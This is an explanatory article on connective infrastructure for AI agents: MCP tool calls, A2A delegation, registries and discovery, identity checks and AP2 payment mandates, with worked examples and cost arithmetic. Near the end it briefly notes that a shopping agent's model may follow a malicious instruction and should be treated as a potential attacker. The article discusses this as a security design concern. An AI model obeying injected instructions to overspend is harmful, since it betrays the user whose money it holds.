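# Agent Protocols, Registries and Payments: Does Connecting AI Agents Matter More Than Building Stronger Models?

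## The claim that connecting AI agents raises what they can do together

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next one. A model alone turns input into output, mostly text, so an agent needs other software to do anything else, such as look up a share price or pay an invoice. Since late 2024, companies and open-source projects have been building shared standards for reaching that software, directories where agents can find it, and payment systems that let programs make purchases. These are part of the connective infrastructure of AI agents, and some researchers think its spread could matter as much as improvements to the models themselves.

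A weaker version of the idea is common. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), which announced what became the main standard for connecting agents to tools, said that even the most sophisticated models were held back by their isolation from data. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, said that agents' usefulness depends on their ability to interact with external systems and internal data. Both organisations were launching standards work at the time, and neither quantified the constraint.

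### One task and the terms it needs

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial analysis divided among four agents. If the job is to analyze a company's finances over five years, Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the work and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings, Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code on the figures to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary. If one year of data is missing and only a commercial seller has it, an agent must also find the seller, show that it may spend the user's money, pay, and check the data it receives.

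The search engine that B queries is a tool, a function that an agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. B must send its query in a form the search engine accepts, and A must send its instruction in a form B accepts. A protocol is a shared set of rules for the form and order of such messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers messages between agents and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. The MCP project's website compares MCP to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same type of socket.

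An agent needs a registry to find the seller. A registry is a searchable list of tools or agents, showing what each one does and how to reach it. The purchase also requires some proof of identity and a way to pay. Connective infrastructure covers protocols, registries, identity systems, payment systems and marketplaces.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a road safety analogy to distinguish an agent from the infrastructure around it. Training a model is like training a driver, while protocols and identity systems are like traffic lights and roundabouts, which change the driver's surroundings. The paper defines the agent to include the software that gives the model its basic functions, such as memory. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and manages its input, is therefore mostly part of the agent.

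In the example, none of the four agents could have produced the financial analysis alone, so testing any one of them would not show what they can do together. The claim is about aggregate competence, meaning the range and difficulty of tasks that a population of AI systems can complete together at a given cost and reliability.

### Counting connectors

Before shared standards, programmers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. OpenAI had introduced "function calling" in 2023, which let models produce structured requests for outside functions. But *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that each software framework described its functions in its own way. A tool prepared for one framework therefore needed a new adapter for the next.

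Connecting each of 20 applications to each of 50 tools takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. If they all adopt one protocol, each application and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) gives the general formula, a reduction from M × N to M + N for M applications and N tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which 5 frameworks and 20 tools need 25 integrations instead of 100.

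The reduction in connectors grows with the network, from fourfold in the small case to about fourteenfold in the large one. The ratio of M × N to M + N is always less than the smaller of M and N, so with 20 applications the reduction stays below twentyfold, however many tools appear. The work of adding one more tool probably matters more in practice. To reach every application, the maker of the fifty-first tool needs 20 connectors without a standard but only one adapter with it, which a small firm may well be willing to write.

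The same arithmetic applies to connections between agents. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), handing off work between agents on different frameworks used to require custom code for every new pairing. A hundred agents form 4,950 possible pairs, but with a common protocol they need only 100 adapters, one for each agent.

These figures overstate the benefit of a standard. The figure of 1,000 connectors is right only if every application uses every tool. If each of the 20 applications uses only five, they need 100 connectors, and 70 adapters are a modest improvement. The figure of 70 is also right only if there is a single standard. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counts at least nine protocols and related projects, three of which are abbreviated ACP. Many of them do different jobs, so they are not all rivals. But if every application and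 tool had to support three competing standards, they would need 3 × 70 = 210 adapters, which is well below 1,000 but more than double the 100 connectors needed when each application uses five tools. Chan and colleagues note that a communication protocol is useful only if both parties can use the same one.

Even one universal standard would leave many problems unsolved. MCP specifies the format of a request to a tool but, according to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), sets no binding rules for who may make one. A company's data warehouse and its automation software may require different kinds of login, and the same connection may have to serve both an employee and an unattended program. MCP also doesn't define what a tool's actions mean or how risky they are. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) concludes that MCP solves connectivity but leaves reliability and governability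 to be solved elsewhere.

The application's side is open too. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of these, 18.9% used a custom MCP client instead of an official library, and only 37.2% required approval before a tool call ran. The sample came from public code repositories, so the shares may differ inside companies. For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight companies, and 80% reported that MCP made them significantly more efficient. The practitioners also complained of fragmentation, trouble coordinating components, and faults that were hard to trace. All of them already worked with MCP, so the 80% figure excludes anyone who had tried it and given up.

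### Three costs of working together

Coordination cost is everything agents and their owners spend on working together instead of on the task. It has three parts, and a shared protocol affects some much more than others.

Connection cost is the cost of finding a tool or agent and making a working link to it. For the missing year of data, it covers the search for a seller, the credentials and the connector. The arithmetic above describes this cost.

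Communication cost is the cost of putting what one agent knows into messages, including what gets lost on the way. Suppose Agent C reads a 200-page filing and passes Agent D ten numbers, but leaves out a footnote explaining that the company changed how it counts revenue in the third year. D then reports growth that never happened, even though every message arrived intact. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, puts losses of this kind under "contextual transaction cost", which includes handoffs, information lost in compression, drift in meaning, the time and text that messages consume, and the burden of checking. Easy connection can also raise communication cost. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, warns that vendors' ready-made MCP servers tend to expose far more tools than a job needs. The agent then has to take in dozens or hundreds of tool descriptions,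 which costs money and slows it down.

Verification cost is the effort of checking who the other party is and whether its work is right. Agent A can either trust D's trends or recompute them, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The problem is worse with the outside seller. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that an agent's promises may be only "cheap talk", because its owner can start and end agents at will and they may never build a reputation worth protecting.

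*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) divides the costs slightly differently, into integration, verification and governance, which covers audits and policy checks on each task. Integration is roughly what this section calls connection cost, governance belongs under verification here, and the paper's cost equation has no separate term for communication. In the model, integration costs grow roughly with the square of the number of providers, but a shared protocol makes them grow only in proportion to that number. Verification costs still grow with the number of tasks. The model is theoretical and has not been formally tested, and both authors founded a company that sells this kind of infrastructure, but the distinction between costs per link and costs per task is valid without the rest of the model.

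Suppose a connector takes ten hours to build, and each task that uses it needs six minutes of checking. Over a thousand tasks, the checking takes 100 hours, so a protocol that eliminated the connection work would save 10 hours out of 110. For a single task, it would save ten hours and leave only six minutes of checking. Standards should therefore matter most for links that agents use once, such as a link to the seller of a missing dataset, and least for links they use all day. Without a standard, many one-off links are never made, because a single purchase doesn't justify ten hours of work on a connector.

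### The claim, read three ways

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that the spread of interaction standards such as MCP and A2A "may be as significant a driver" of general capability as the development of individual agents' skills. They were arguing for taking seriously the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They did not quantify the effect or claim that connecting agents matters more than building stronger models.

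People can mean quite different things by this claim. The additive reading is only that better infrastructure increases what agents can do in total. This is hard to deny, since an agent that can't access filings can't analyse them. The only real dispute is over the size of the increase.

The multiplicative reading is that infrastructure and better models each make the other more valuable. If so, the same new tools should help a strong model more than a weak one, which can be tested. But tools can also help the weaker user more, as a calculator does for someone bad at arithmetic. If agent tools mostly work like calculators, infrastructure partly replaces model capability instead of multiplying it.

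The comparative reading, that infrastructure matters more than better models, is the one that gets attention, but it has no meaning as it stands. If aggregate competence were simply model quality times infrastructure quality, asking which contributes more would be like asking whether a field owes its area to its length or its width. We can compare the effect of an extra metre of length with that of an extra metre of width, but models and protocols have no common unit. The claim could be comparing one new model with a thousand new tools, a dollar spent on each, or a year's progress in each. An investor wants the answer per dollar and a forecaster wants it per year, and those answers could easily be opposite.

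### The freeze test

One way to fix the units is to compare the progress each side makes over the same period. The freeze test compares how far aggregate competence would rise if models improved while infrastructure stayed the same with how far it would rise if infrastructure improved while models stayed the same. On the comparative reading, the claim is that the second rise would be larger.

Here is an invented case, with the number of tasks out of 100 that a population of agents completes at a fixed budget.

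| | Infrastructure at the start | Infrastructure at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | 20 | 30 |
| Models at the end | 40 | 70 |

Better models alone add 20 tasks and better infrastructure alone adds 10, so the comparative reading is false in this case. The multiplicative reading is true, because the same infrastructure adds 10 tasks with the old models and 30 with the new ones. Both improvements together add 50 tasks, 20 of which require both. Arguments go wrong when they assign credit for these 20 according to which improvement came first. Someone who sees the models improve first will credit infrastructure with 30 of the 50 tasks and conclude that it matters more, while someone who sees infrastructure improve first will credit it with only 10 and conclude the opposite. The freeze test avoids this by measuring both rises from the same starting point.

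The choice of tasks matters as much. Even a very good model can't buy a dataset without some way to pay, but proving a theorem in pure mathematics may require almost no connection.

Better models also reduce the work of connecting agents, even when protocols don't change. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that capable models can use machine-readable services without much custom code, and can click through a website as a person would when it offers no such service. Anthropic noted in its 2024 announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already good at building MCP servers quickly. The test therefore needs a rule for separating the effects of models and infrastructure. The natural rule is to count connectors that a model writes for itself as part of the model's contribution, and shared protocols, registries and payment systems as infrastructure. This somewhat favors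 models. The harness also has to stay the same in both runs, because otherwise its improvements could be credited to either side.

Models and infrastructure have been improving together since 2024, and nobody can hold one fixed in the real world to measure the effect of the other. A laboratory can run a small version of the test by giving an older and a newer model the same tasks, with and without a set of tools, which covers all four combinations. The larger claim depends on registries, sellers and unfamiliar agents, which are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

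## How agents call tools and hand work to one another

MCP divides the software between a model and its tools into a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or coding assistant, and it includes the harness. The client is the component inside the host that sends and receives MCP messages, and a host normally runs one client for each server. The server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's laptop or in another company's data center.

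### A tool call in MCP

The client begins by requesting a list of tools. The server replies with an entry for each one, giving its name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which sets out in machine-readable form what arguments the tool takes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, uses a weather service as its example. In the financial analysis from the previous section, a server that holds company accounts might offer this tool:

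```json
{
  "name": "get_revenue",
  "description": "Annual revenue of a listed company, in US dollars",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "company": { "type": "string" },
      "year": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["company", "year"]
  }
}
```

The harness puts this entry into the model's context, the text that the model receives as input, together with the user's request. The model then chooses whether to use the tool. It knows little about the tool beyond the description and the schema, so a vague description can lead it to the wrong tool or to none. If the model picks `get_revenue`, it writes out the name and the arguments, and the client turns them into a call. Leaving out some required information about the client, the message looks like this:

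```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_revenue",
    "arguments": { "company": "Acme", "year": 2023 }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, runs the query and returns the result, often as text. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. Because the model never contacts the server directly, the host can stop a call before it goes out. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, though most of the applications Majeed and colleagues examined didn't require approval.

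Tool calls often fail, and MCP reports the failures in a way that suits language models. If a request names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a technical error, which a model can seldom fix. If the request is well formed but contains a bad value, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. A model that tries to book a flight for a past date, for example, would receive a message giving today's date and saying that the flight must be in the future, and could then try again. In conventional software, a programmer would have to anticipate the mistake and write code to handle it. With MCP, the model works out the correction itself, so the error message is more useful to a model that can act on it.

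A server can also request more information during a call. It returns a result marked "input required" with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted in the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), wants its tools to confirm the cost of a new project with the user this way, or to check before running a query that would delete data.

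A tool may also have a schema for its output. The server's structured results must then fit the schema, and the client should check that they do. This check can confirm that a revenue figure is a number, but not that it is correct. Tools can also carry annotations describing their behavior, which the specification requires clients to distrust unless they come from a trusted server. A server's name doesn't reliably identify it, because two servers may use the same name.

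### What changed when MCP dropped sessions

MCP's maintainers name each version of the specification by its date. The current version, 2026-07-28, mainly changes how servers run. In earlier versions, a client opened a connection with a handshake in which the two sides exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client attached to its later requests.

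This is easy to manage when one server works for one user. But a busy service runs many copies of the server behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across them. If there are ten copies, requests are spread evenly, and only one copy has a client's session in memory, about nine in ten of that client's later requests will reach a copy with no record of the session.

Operators could use sticky routing, which sends each client back to the same copy every time, or keep the session details in a store that all the copies could read. Sticky routing makes it harder to spread work evenly, and the client loses its session if that copy fails. A shared store is one more system to run. McCaffrey (2026), a core maintainer of MCP, points out in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that operators had this trouble even when the tools needed no memory of earlier requests. A tool that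 looks up a company's revenue for 2023, for example, needs no such memory.

The new version is stateless, meaning the protocol no longer relies on information the server has stored about a connection. Every request carries its own protocol version and a description of the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. The tool's name is also in the request's header, so a company's gateway can route or limit calls without inspecting the body of each message. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) had listed such inspection among the burdens of running a remote server.

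Tool lists also became cheaper to use. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that a server's list no longer varies between connections, and that the server now states how long a client may keep it, which is five minutes in the specification's weather example. Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time. This saves money because many model providers can reuse earlier processing when the start of the model's input repeats exactly, and reordering the tools would prevent that.

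Some jobs do need memory, such as filling a shopping basket over several calls. The server now creates an identifier for the basket and returns it in an ordinary result, and the model includes it in each later call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, since the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But if the model drops or garbles the identifier, the next call will fail. On a server with no login, anyone who obtains the identifier can use the basket, so the specification advises making identifiers hard to guess and limiting their lifetime.

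The revision matters to the comparison with better models mostly because it lowers what a tool's owner pays to keep a connection available. It gives no new abilities to an agent that already had `get_revenue`. In the freeze test, the gain would appear as more tasks completed on the same budget, and perhaps as more companies willing to run a server. The size of that gain is unclear. The release announcement quotes more than a dozen companies praising the new version, but most are vendors with MCP products, and none says how much it saves in hosting costs. Developers also have to rewrite servers that relied on session IDs.

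### Delegating a task in A2A

In A2A, a client agent hands work to a remote agent. The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable file normally kept at a fixed address on the remote agent's web domain. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), the card gives the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it accepts requests, the kinds of login it accepts, and a list of skills with descriptions and example requests.

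In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Eon, a cloud data company, described how it uses these cards. Its assistant has an orchestrator that passes questions to specialist agents. For each remote specialist, Eon's software turns the card into a tool description, so the orchestrator's model can choose the specialist as it would choose any other tool. An administrator can add an agent by pasting in its address and credentials, without Eon releasing new code. A remote agent's description of itself therefore helps determine how much work it receives.

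Having read the card, the client sends a message made up of one or more parts, which can contain text, files or structured data. A text request could be as simple as this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Find Acme's revenue for 2023." }]
  }
}
```

The last line shows how this differs from the MCP call. The MCP call must give a company and a year in labeled fields, and the server can reject it if either is missing. A2A specifies the message's outer structure, but the request inside can be ordinary prose, which the remote agent's model has to interpret. A client can therefore ask for things the remote agent's designers didn't anticipate, but the model may misinterpret the request in a way that no schema would catch.

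The remote agent can answer a simple request immediately. For longer work it creates a task, a record with its own ID and a state that both sides can track. A task begins as `SUBMITTED`, moves to `WORKING`, and ends as `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`. It can also pause as `INPUT_REQUIRED` when the remote agent needs more information, or as `AUTH_REQUIRED` when it needs credentials. The same task resumes when the client supplies them. After a task has ended, a follow-up request needs a new task, though the client can group the two under one context ID.

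The output of a task is an artifact, such as a document, an image or a table of data. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how the client can wait for it. By default, the client's request stays open until the task ends or pauses. This suits a five-second answer, but a twenty-minute research job may exceed the time limit of a gateway along the way. The client can instead check the task at intervals, or register a web address to which the remote agent will send updates. It can also open a stream, a connection over which the remote agent sends each change of state and each piece of output as it becomes available. If the stream breaks, the client can resubscribe to the task only while the task is unfinished, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

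### Why the remote agent is opaque

The client sees the remote agent's card, the task's states and whatever the agent returns, but not its model, memory, tools or plans. This is deliberate, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles so that agents can work together based on their declared abilities without revealing how they operate.

Companies have good reasons to want this. A data seller won't give every customer access to its database or to the instructions it gives its model, and it may want to replace the model without asking customers to change anything. Eon had three specialists that needed to run outside its main program. It could have written private connections for two of them. The third was an agent that a customer might build on a framework Eon doesn't run, with code Eon would never see, so the connection would work only through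 a shared contract that neither side had written for the other.

The drawback of delegating over A2A is that the client can't tell how the remote agent reached its answer. The remote agent might have queried an audited database, copied a number from a news story or guessed, and the artifact could look the same. Eon's engineers choose between MCP and A2A based on which side decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the calling agent interprets them. When Eon's assistant delegates a question over A2A, the remote agent decides which tables to combine and how to define the quantity being asked about. Delegation reduces the communication needed because the caller doesn't have to learn the seller's data, but without that knowledge the caller is poorly placed to check the answer.

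Eon found two problems that made this worse: its customers' definitions depend on who is asking, and A2A has no standard field for that person's identity. "Active customer" can mean different things to different teams or regions, but the remote agent would answer as if a generic program had asked. Eon worked around this by putting the user's identity in the context ID, which it could do because it controlled both ends. Version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from inventing context IDs unless they know how the server will process them.

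The larger gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. A2A didn't carry enough of it for a second person to check a figure, so Eon wrote an extension to supply it. An extension is useful only if both agents support it. If every company writes its own, each pairing of agents will again need the custom work that A2A was supposed to remove. This is one company's experience with version 0.3, and Eon says it would choose A2A again. But version 1.0 has the same extension mechanism, and an unfamiliar seller's agent would have no reason to support Eon's extension.

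### Versions, alternatives and governance

A2A's version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. Rijo reports that by November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Version 1.0 changed so many details from 0.3 that Ghumare calls almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, wrong at the level of individual fields. The second part of the guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* (September 2026), notes that the JavaScript development kit reached 1.0 four months after the specification did. During such a gap, an agent that accepts work from everyone must support both versions, so it needs two adapters instead of the one assumed in the M + N calculation.

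MCP's maintainers are trying to make its changes easier to plan for. Features they retire will keep working for at least twelve months. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced two releases a year, the next due on 30 March 2027. Proposals that aren't ready will wait for a later release, and developers will get test versions of the main development kits about six weeks before each release.

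The division between the two protocols is also becoming less clear. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* illustrates the usual division with a shop whose inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP and whose order agent contacts suppliers through A2A. But MCP now has an extension for long-running work, also called Tasks, which lets a server return an ID while the work continues. The client can check on progress, supply input and collect the result after a crash, much as it would in A2A. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes updates that a server can send without a request, a standard way to recognize agents, and rules for delegating limited authority to sub-agents. An MCP working group is also designing a Server Card, which would describe a server to clients that haven't connected to it. If this continues, developers will have two standard ways to delegate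 a long task, and some will have to support both.

Other projects overlap with MCP and A2A or supplement them. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did much the same job as A2A and merged into it in August 2025. Agent Network Protocol connects agents on the open internet that share no company or platform. Each agent gets an identifier, and its owner can prove control of that identifier without a central authority. Two agents can also negotiate which message format to use. AGNTCY, which Cisco started in 2025, supplies supporting infrastructure, such as a directory and a secure transport layer, and works with both MCP and A2A. Agent Network Protocol and AGNTCY focus more on helping agents find unfamiliar agents and establish trust with them, while MCP and A2A have concentrated on the exchange that follows.

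Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, which A2A Protocol presented as protection from control by any single vendor.

That protection is limited. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project explained when it joined that the foundation's governing board controls budgets, membership and the approval of new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. The maintainers who ran MCP before the donation continued to run it afterwards. A company that builds on MCP can be more confident that Anthropic won't withdraw it or start charging for it, but joining the foundation did not by itself give outsiders more say over the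 next version. Belonging to the same foundation also doesn't oblige the two projects to divide the work between them.

### One task through both protocols

Suppose Agent A, the orchestrator in the financial analysis, lacks Acme's 2023 revenue, and a seller's agent can provide it. Agent A already has the seller's address, and the user has a subscription.

Agent A's client fetches the seller's Agent Card, finds a skill for historical accounts and sends its request over A2A. The seller's agent creates a task and pauses it at `AUTH_REQUIRED` until Agent A supplies proof of the subscription. The seller's agent then acts as an MCP client. It gets the list of tools from an MCP server that provides access to the seller's database, and its model selects `get_revenue`.

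The database holds two figures because Acme changed how it counts revenue that year. The seller's agent moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and asks which accounting rule to use. Agent A asks for the new one, which matches its figures for 2024. The seller's agent retrieves the number, returns it as an artifact and marks the task `COMPLETED`. It does not tell Agent A that it used MCP, and it does not need to give the database server any information about Agent A.

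The table shows how the protocols affect each cost, compared with custom software for the same job.

| Step | Connection cost | Communication cost | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A reads the Agent Card (A2A) | Lower | Lower, because the card states skills and formats | Unchanged, because the seller wrote the card |
| Agent A sends the request (A2A) | Lower | Unchanged, because the request is ordinary prose | Unchanged |
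| The task pauses for credentials (A2A) | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged, because the seller must still check them |
| The seller's agent lists tools (MCP) | Lower | Lower for the form of a call, but higher if the list is long | Unchanged |
| The seller's agent calls the tool (MCP) | Lower | Lower, because the arguments have labels and types | Slightly lower, because the server rejects malformed calls |
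| The task pauses for a question (A2A) | Unchanged | Lower, if the agent notices the ambiguity | Unchanged |
| The seller's agent returns the artifact (A2A) | Lower | Unchanged, unless both sides share a format for provenance | Unchanged |
| Agent A checks the figure (neither) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Nearly every step makes agents easier to connect, but verification remains almost as hard. Pausing to ask a question improves the answer more than any other step. A2A provides a state for asking about the accounting rule, but the seller's model has to notice that there is something to ask.

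Suppose it doesn't notice. Say Acme's 2023 revenue was $412 million under the old rule and $371 million under the new one, and its 2024 revenue was $390 million under the new rule. Under the new rule, revenue grew by about 5% in 2024. If the seller's agent returns $412 million for 2023, the analysis will instead report a fall of about 5%. As with the footnote that Agent C left out in the earlier example, nothing would be wrong with the messages themselves. The task would still end as `COMPLETED`, because that state records only that the remote agent reported the work as finished.

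The seller could prevent this error by adding a required argument for the accounting rule to `get_revenue`. The seller's agent would then have to choose a rule on every call, and would be more likely to ask which one to use. Good schemas can build in some shared meaning this way, but someone has to anticipate each ambiguity, and Acme's accounts may contain others. Agent A could also ask the seller's agent to explain how it chose the figure, but would have to trust the explanation too. Buying the figure from a second seller would be a better check if that seller had an independent source, and A2A would make the seller easy to connect to. But Agent A would have to pay twice and, if the two figures disagreed, work out which one to use.

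## How agents find, identify and pay one another

In the last example, Agent A already had the seller's address and the user had a subscription. An orchestrator that finds a year of data missing will often have neither. It must find a seller, check who runs it, show that it has permission to spend the user's money, and pay. Companies have been building separate systems for these steps since 2025, and several are still drafts or previews.

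### Finding a seller

A seller can easily publish an Agent Card at a fixed address on its website, but another agent can read the card only if it already has the site's URL. Otherwise, the agent needs a registry or a search service to find the seller.

The MCP project opened an official registry as a preview in September 2025, and its documentation still calls it a preview. The registry stores descriptions of MCP servers, not their code. The launch announcement described these entries as self-reported because the servers' maintainers write them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). To publish an entry, a developer must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. For example, only the owner of example.com can publish `com.example/accounts`, so an impostor can't publish under a known company's domain but could still buy a similar-looking one.

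The registry does little else to vet servers. It leaves security scanning to the package stores that host the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so returning the wrong revenue for Acme would not be grounds for removing a server.

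The maintainers intend applications to get the official registry's entries from marketplaces, not by querying it directly. Marketplaces copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and may add ratings or drop servers they don't like. The registry doesn't accept servers on a company's private network, so a company that wants a list of its internal tools has to run its own registry.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in summer 2026, works more like web search. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, an early draft, have each publisher put a catalog file at a standard address on its own website. A data seller's entry might look like this:

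```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:ai:example.com:accounts:history",
  "displayName": "Company accounts archive",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://example.com/agents/accounts.json",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "find a listed company's revenue for 2023",
    "get ten years of profit figures for a retailer"
  ]
}
```

Search services crawl and index these files. An agent sends a service a plain-language description of what it needs and gets back a ranked list of entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. The service may also refer the agent to other search services. The `type` field shows that this entry leads to an A2A Agent Card, so an agent that chooses this seller then communicates with it through A2A.

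ARD also reduces how much text a model has to read. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* estimates that hundreds of thousands of tools already exist, far too many to describe in a model's context. With ARD, the search happens outside the model, and only the matching entries enter its context. GitHub's coding assistant uses ARD this way.

The ARD specification is still a draft, and its governance is unclear. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a profile of version 0.9, lists eleven contributing organizations but no foundation, charter or working groups. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* on specification.website, however, lists it as a Linux Foundation project.

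Two other designs spread the list across more owners. *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) describes AGNTCY's system, in which many directories store records of agents and their skills and a routing protocol links the directories. ARD could run on top of this system, because ARD defines only the form of a search and its reply. AGNTCY (2026) points out that ARD leaves storage, identity and routing open and doesn't include a working search service. The NANDA index, which MIT researchers proposed in 2025, is a small central list that maps each agent's identifier to the address of a signed description. The agent's owner keeps the description elsewhere and can update it without changing the index.

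| System | Where the description is | Who decides what an agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card alone | The seller's website | Whoever gave the agent the address |
| Official MCP Registry | One central list | Mostly the marketplaces that copy the list |
| ARD | The seller's website, with copies in search indexes | The operator of each search service |
| AGNTCY's directory | Many linked directories | The operators of the directories that a search reaches |
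| NANDA index | A place the owner chooses, with a pointer in the index | The index's operator and any search service built on it |

Anyone with a website can publish in ARD, but publishing doesn't guarantee being found. Microsoft writes, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set," and presents this as an advantage for companies, which can limit their agents to approved sellers. Branscombe sees the same control as a reason so many firms want to write the discovery standard. A person searching the web can scroll past a sponsored or poor result, but an agent may take the first entry that fits. Sellers also write the descriptions and sample queries that the search services use for ranking, so a seller could probably raise its score by matching its text to common requests, even if its data is bad.

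Discovery is also the part of this infrastructure that better models could most easily replace. Microsoft argues that ordinary web search isn't enough because web pages don't list a service's inputs and required permissions in a standard format. A strong model could often work these out from the seller's documentation and write its own connector. Under the freeze test's rule, that would count as progress in the model. ARD would still make the search take less work and produce fewer errors, particularly for weaker models.

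### Checking who the seller is

A publisher can sign a catalog entry or an Agent Card with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the text. The difficulty is getting the right public key. In ARD, the client fetches the key from an address given in the entry. specification.website warns that the check is circular if the same person can change both the catalog and the keys. For instance, an intruder who took over Acme's web server could replace both, and the forged entry would pass the check.

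Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are names that can be used to look up a set of public keys, and no central authority has to issue them. Some forms keep the keys on a blockchain. But ARD's examples use `did:web:acme.com`, which points to a file on acme.com, so it is only as secure as Acme's control of its website.

Even a perfect identity check shows only who published the entry. A publisher can add links to audit reports, such as SOC 2, a common audit of a service company's security controls, and an agent can limit its search to entries that list one. The search service only matches the label, so the client still has to open the report and confirm that it is genuine. Agent Finder, a guide to ARD searches, tells clients never to treat the relevance score as a trust rating and to verify the publisher before connecting.

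Software can do most of these identity checks at little cost per seller. The checks rule out some impostors, but they don't show whether Acme's revenue is $412 million or $371 million.

### Giving an agent permission to spend

The seller also needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend the user's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user allows. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the credential provider, which supplies the user's card or other means of payment. In the current version, 0.2, each mandate can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one specific purchase. Older guides, such as PayPal's, describe a different set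 of mandates.

If the user is present, they see the final order and sign the closed mandates themselves. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens when the user wants to leave the agent to it:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that state what it may buy, its budget and which payment methods it may use.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, not by a language model, shows these limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.
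3. The user leaves. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant sends back a signed order with the exact items and price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits and charges the token through its payment processor. The agent receives a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

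AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. If the agent's model misreads a price or follows a malicious instruction, a payment that exceeds the budget should still fail. This makes it safer to let an unreliable model spend money. But the code can check only limits written in a form it can evaluate. A limit such as "no more than $5" is easy to enforce, but "a correct figure under the new accounting rule" would be hard.

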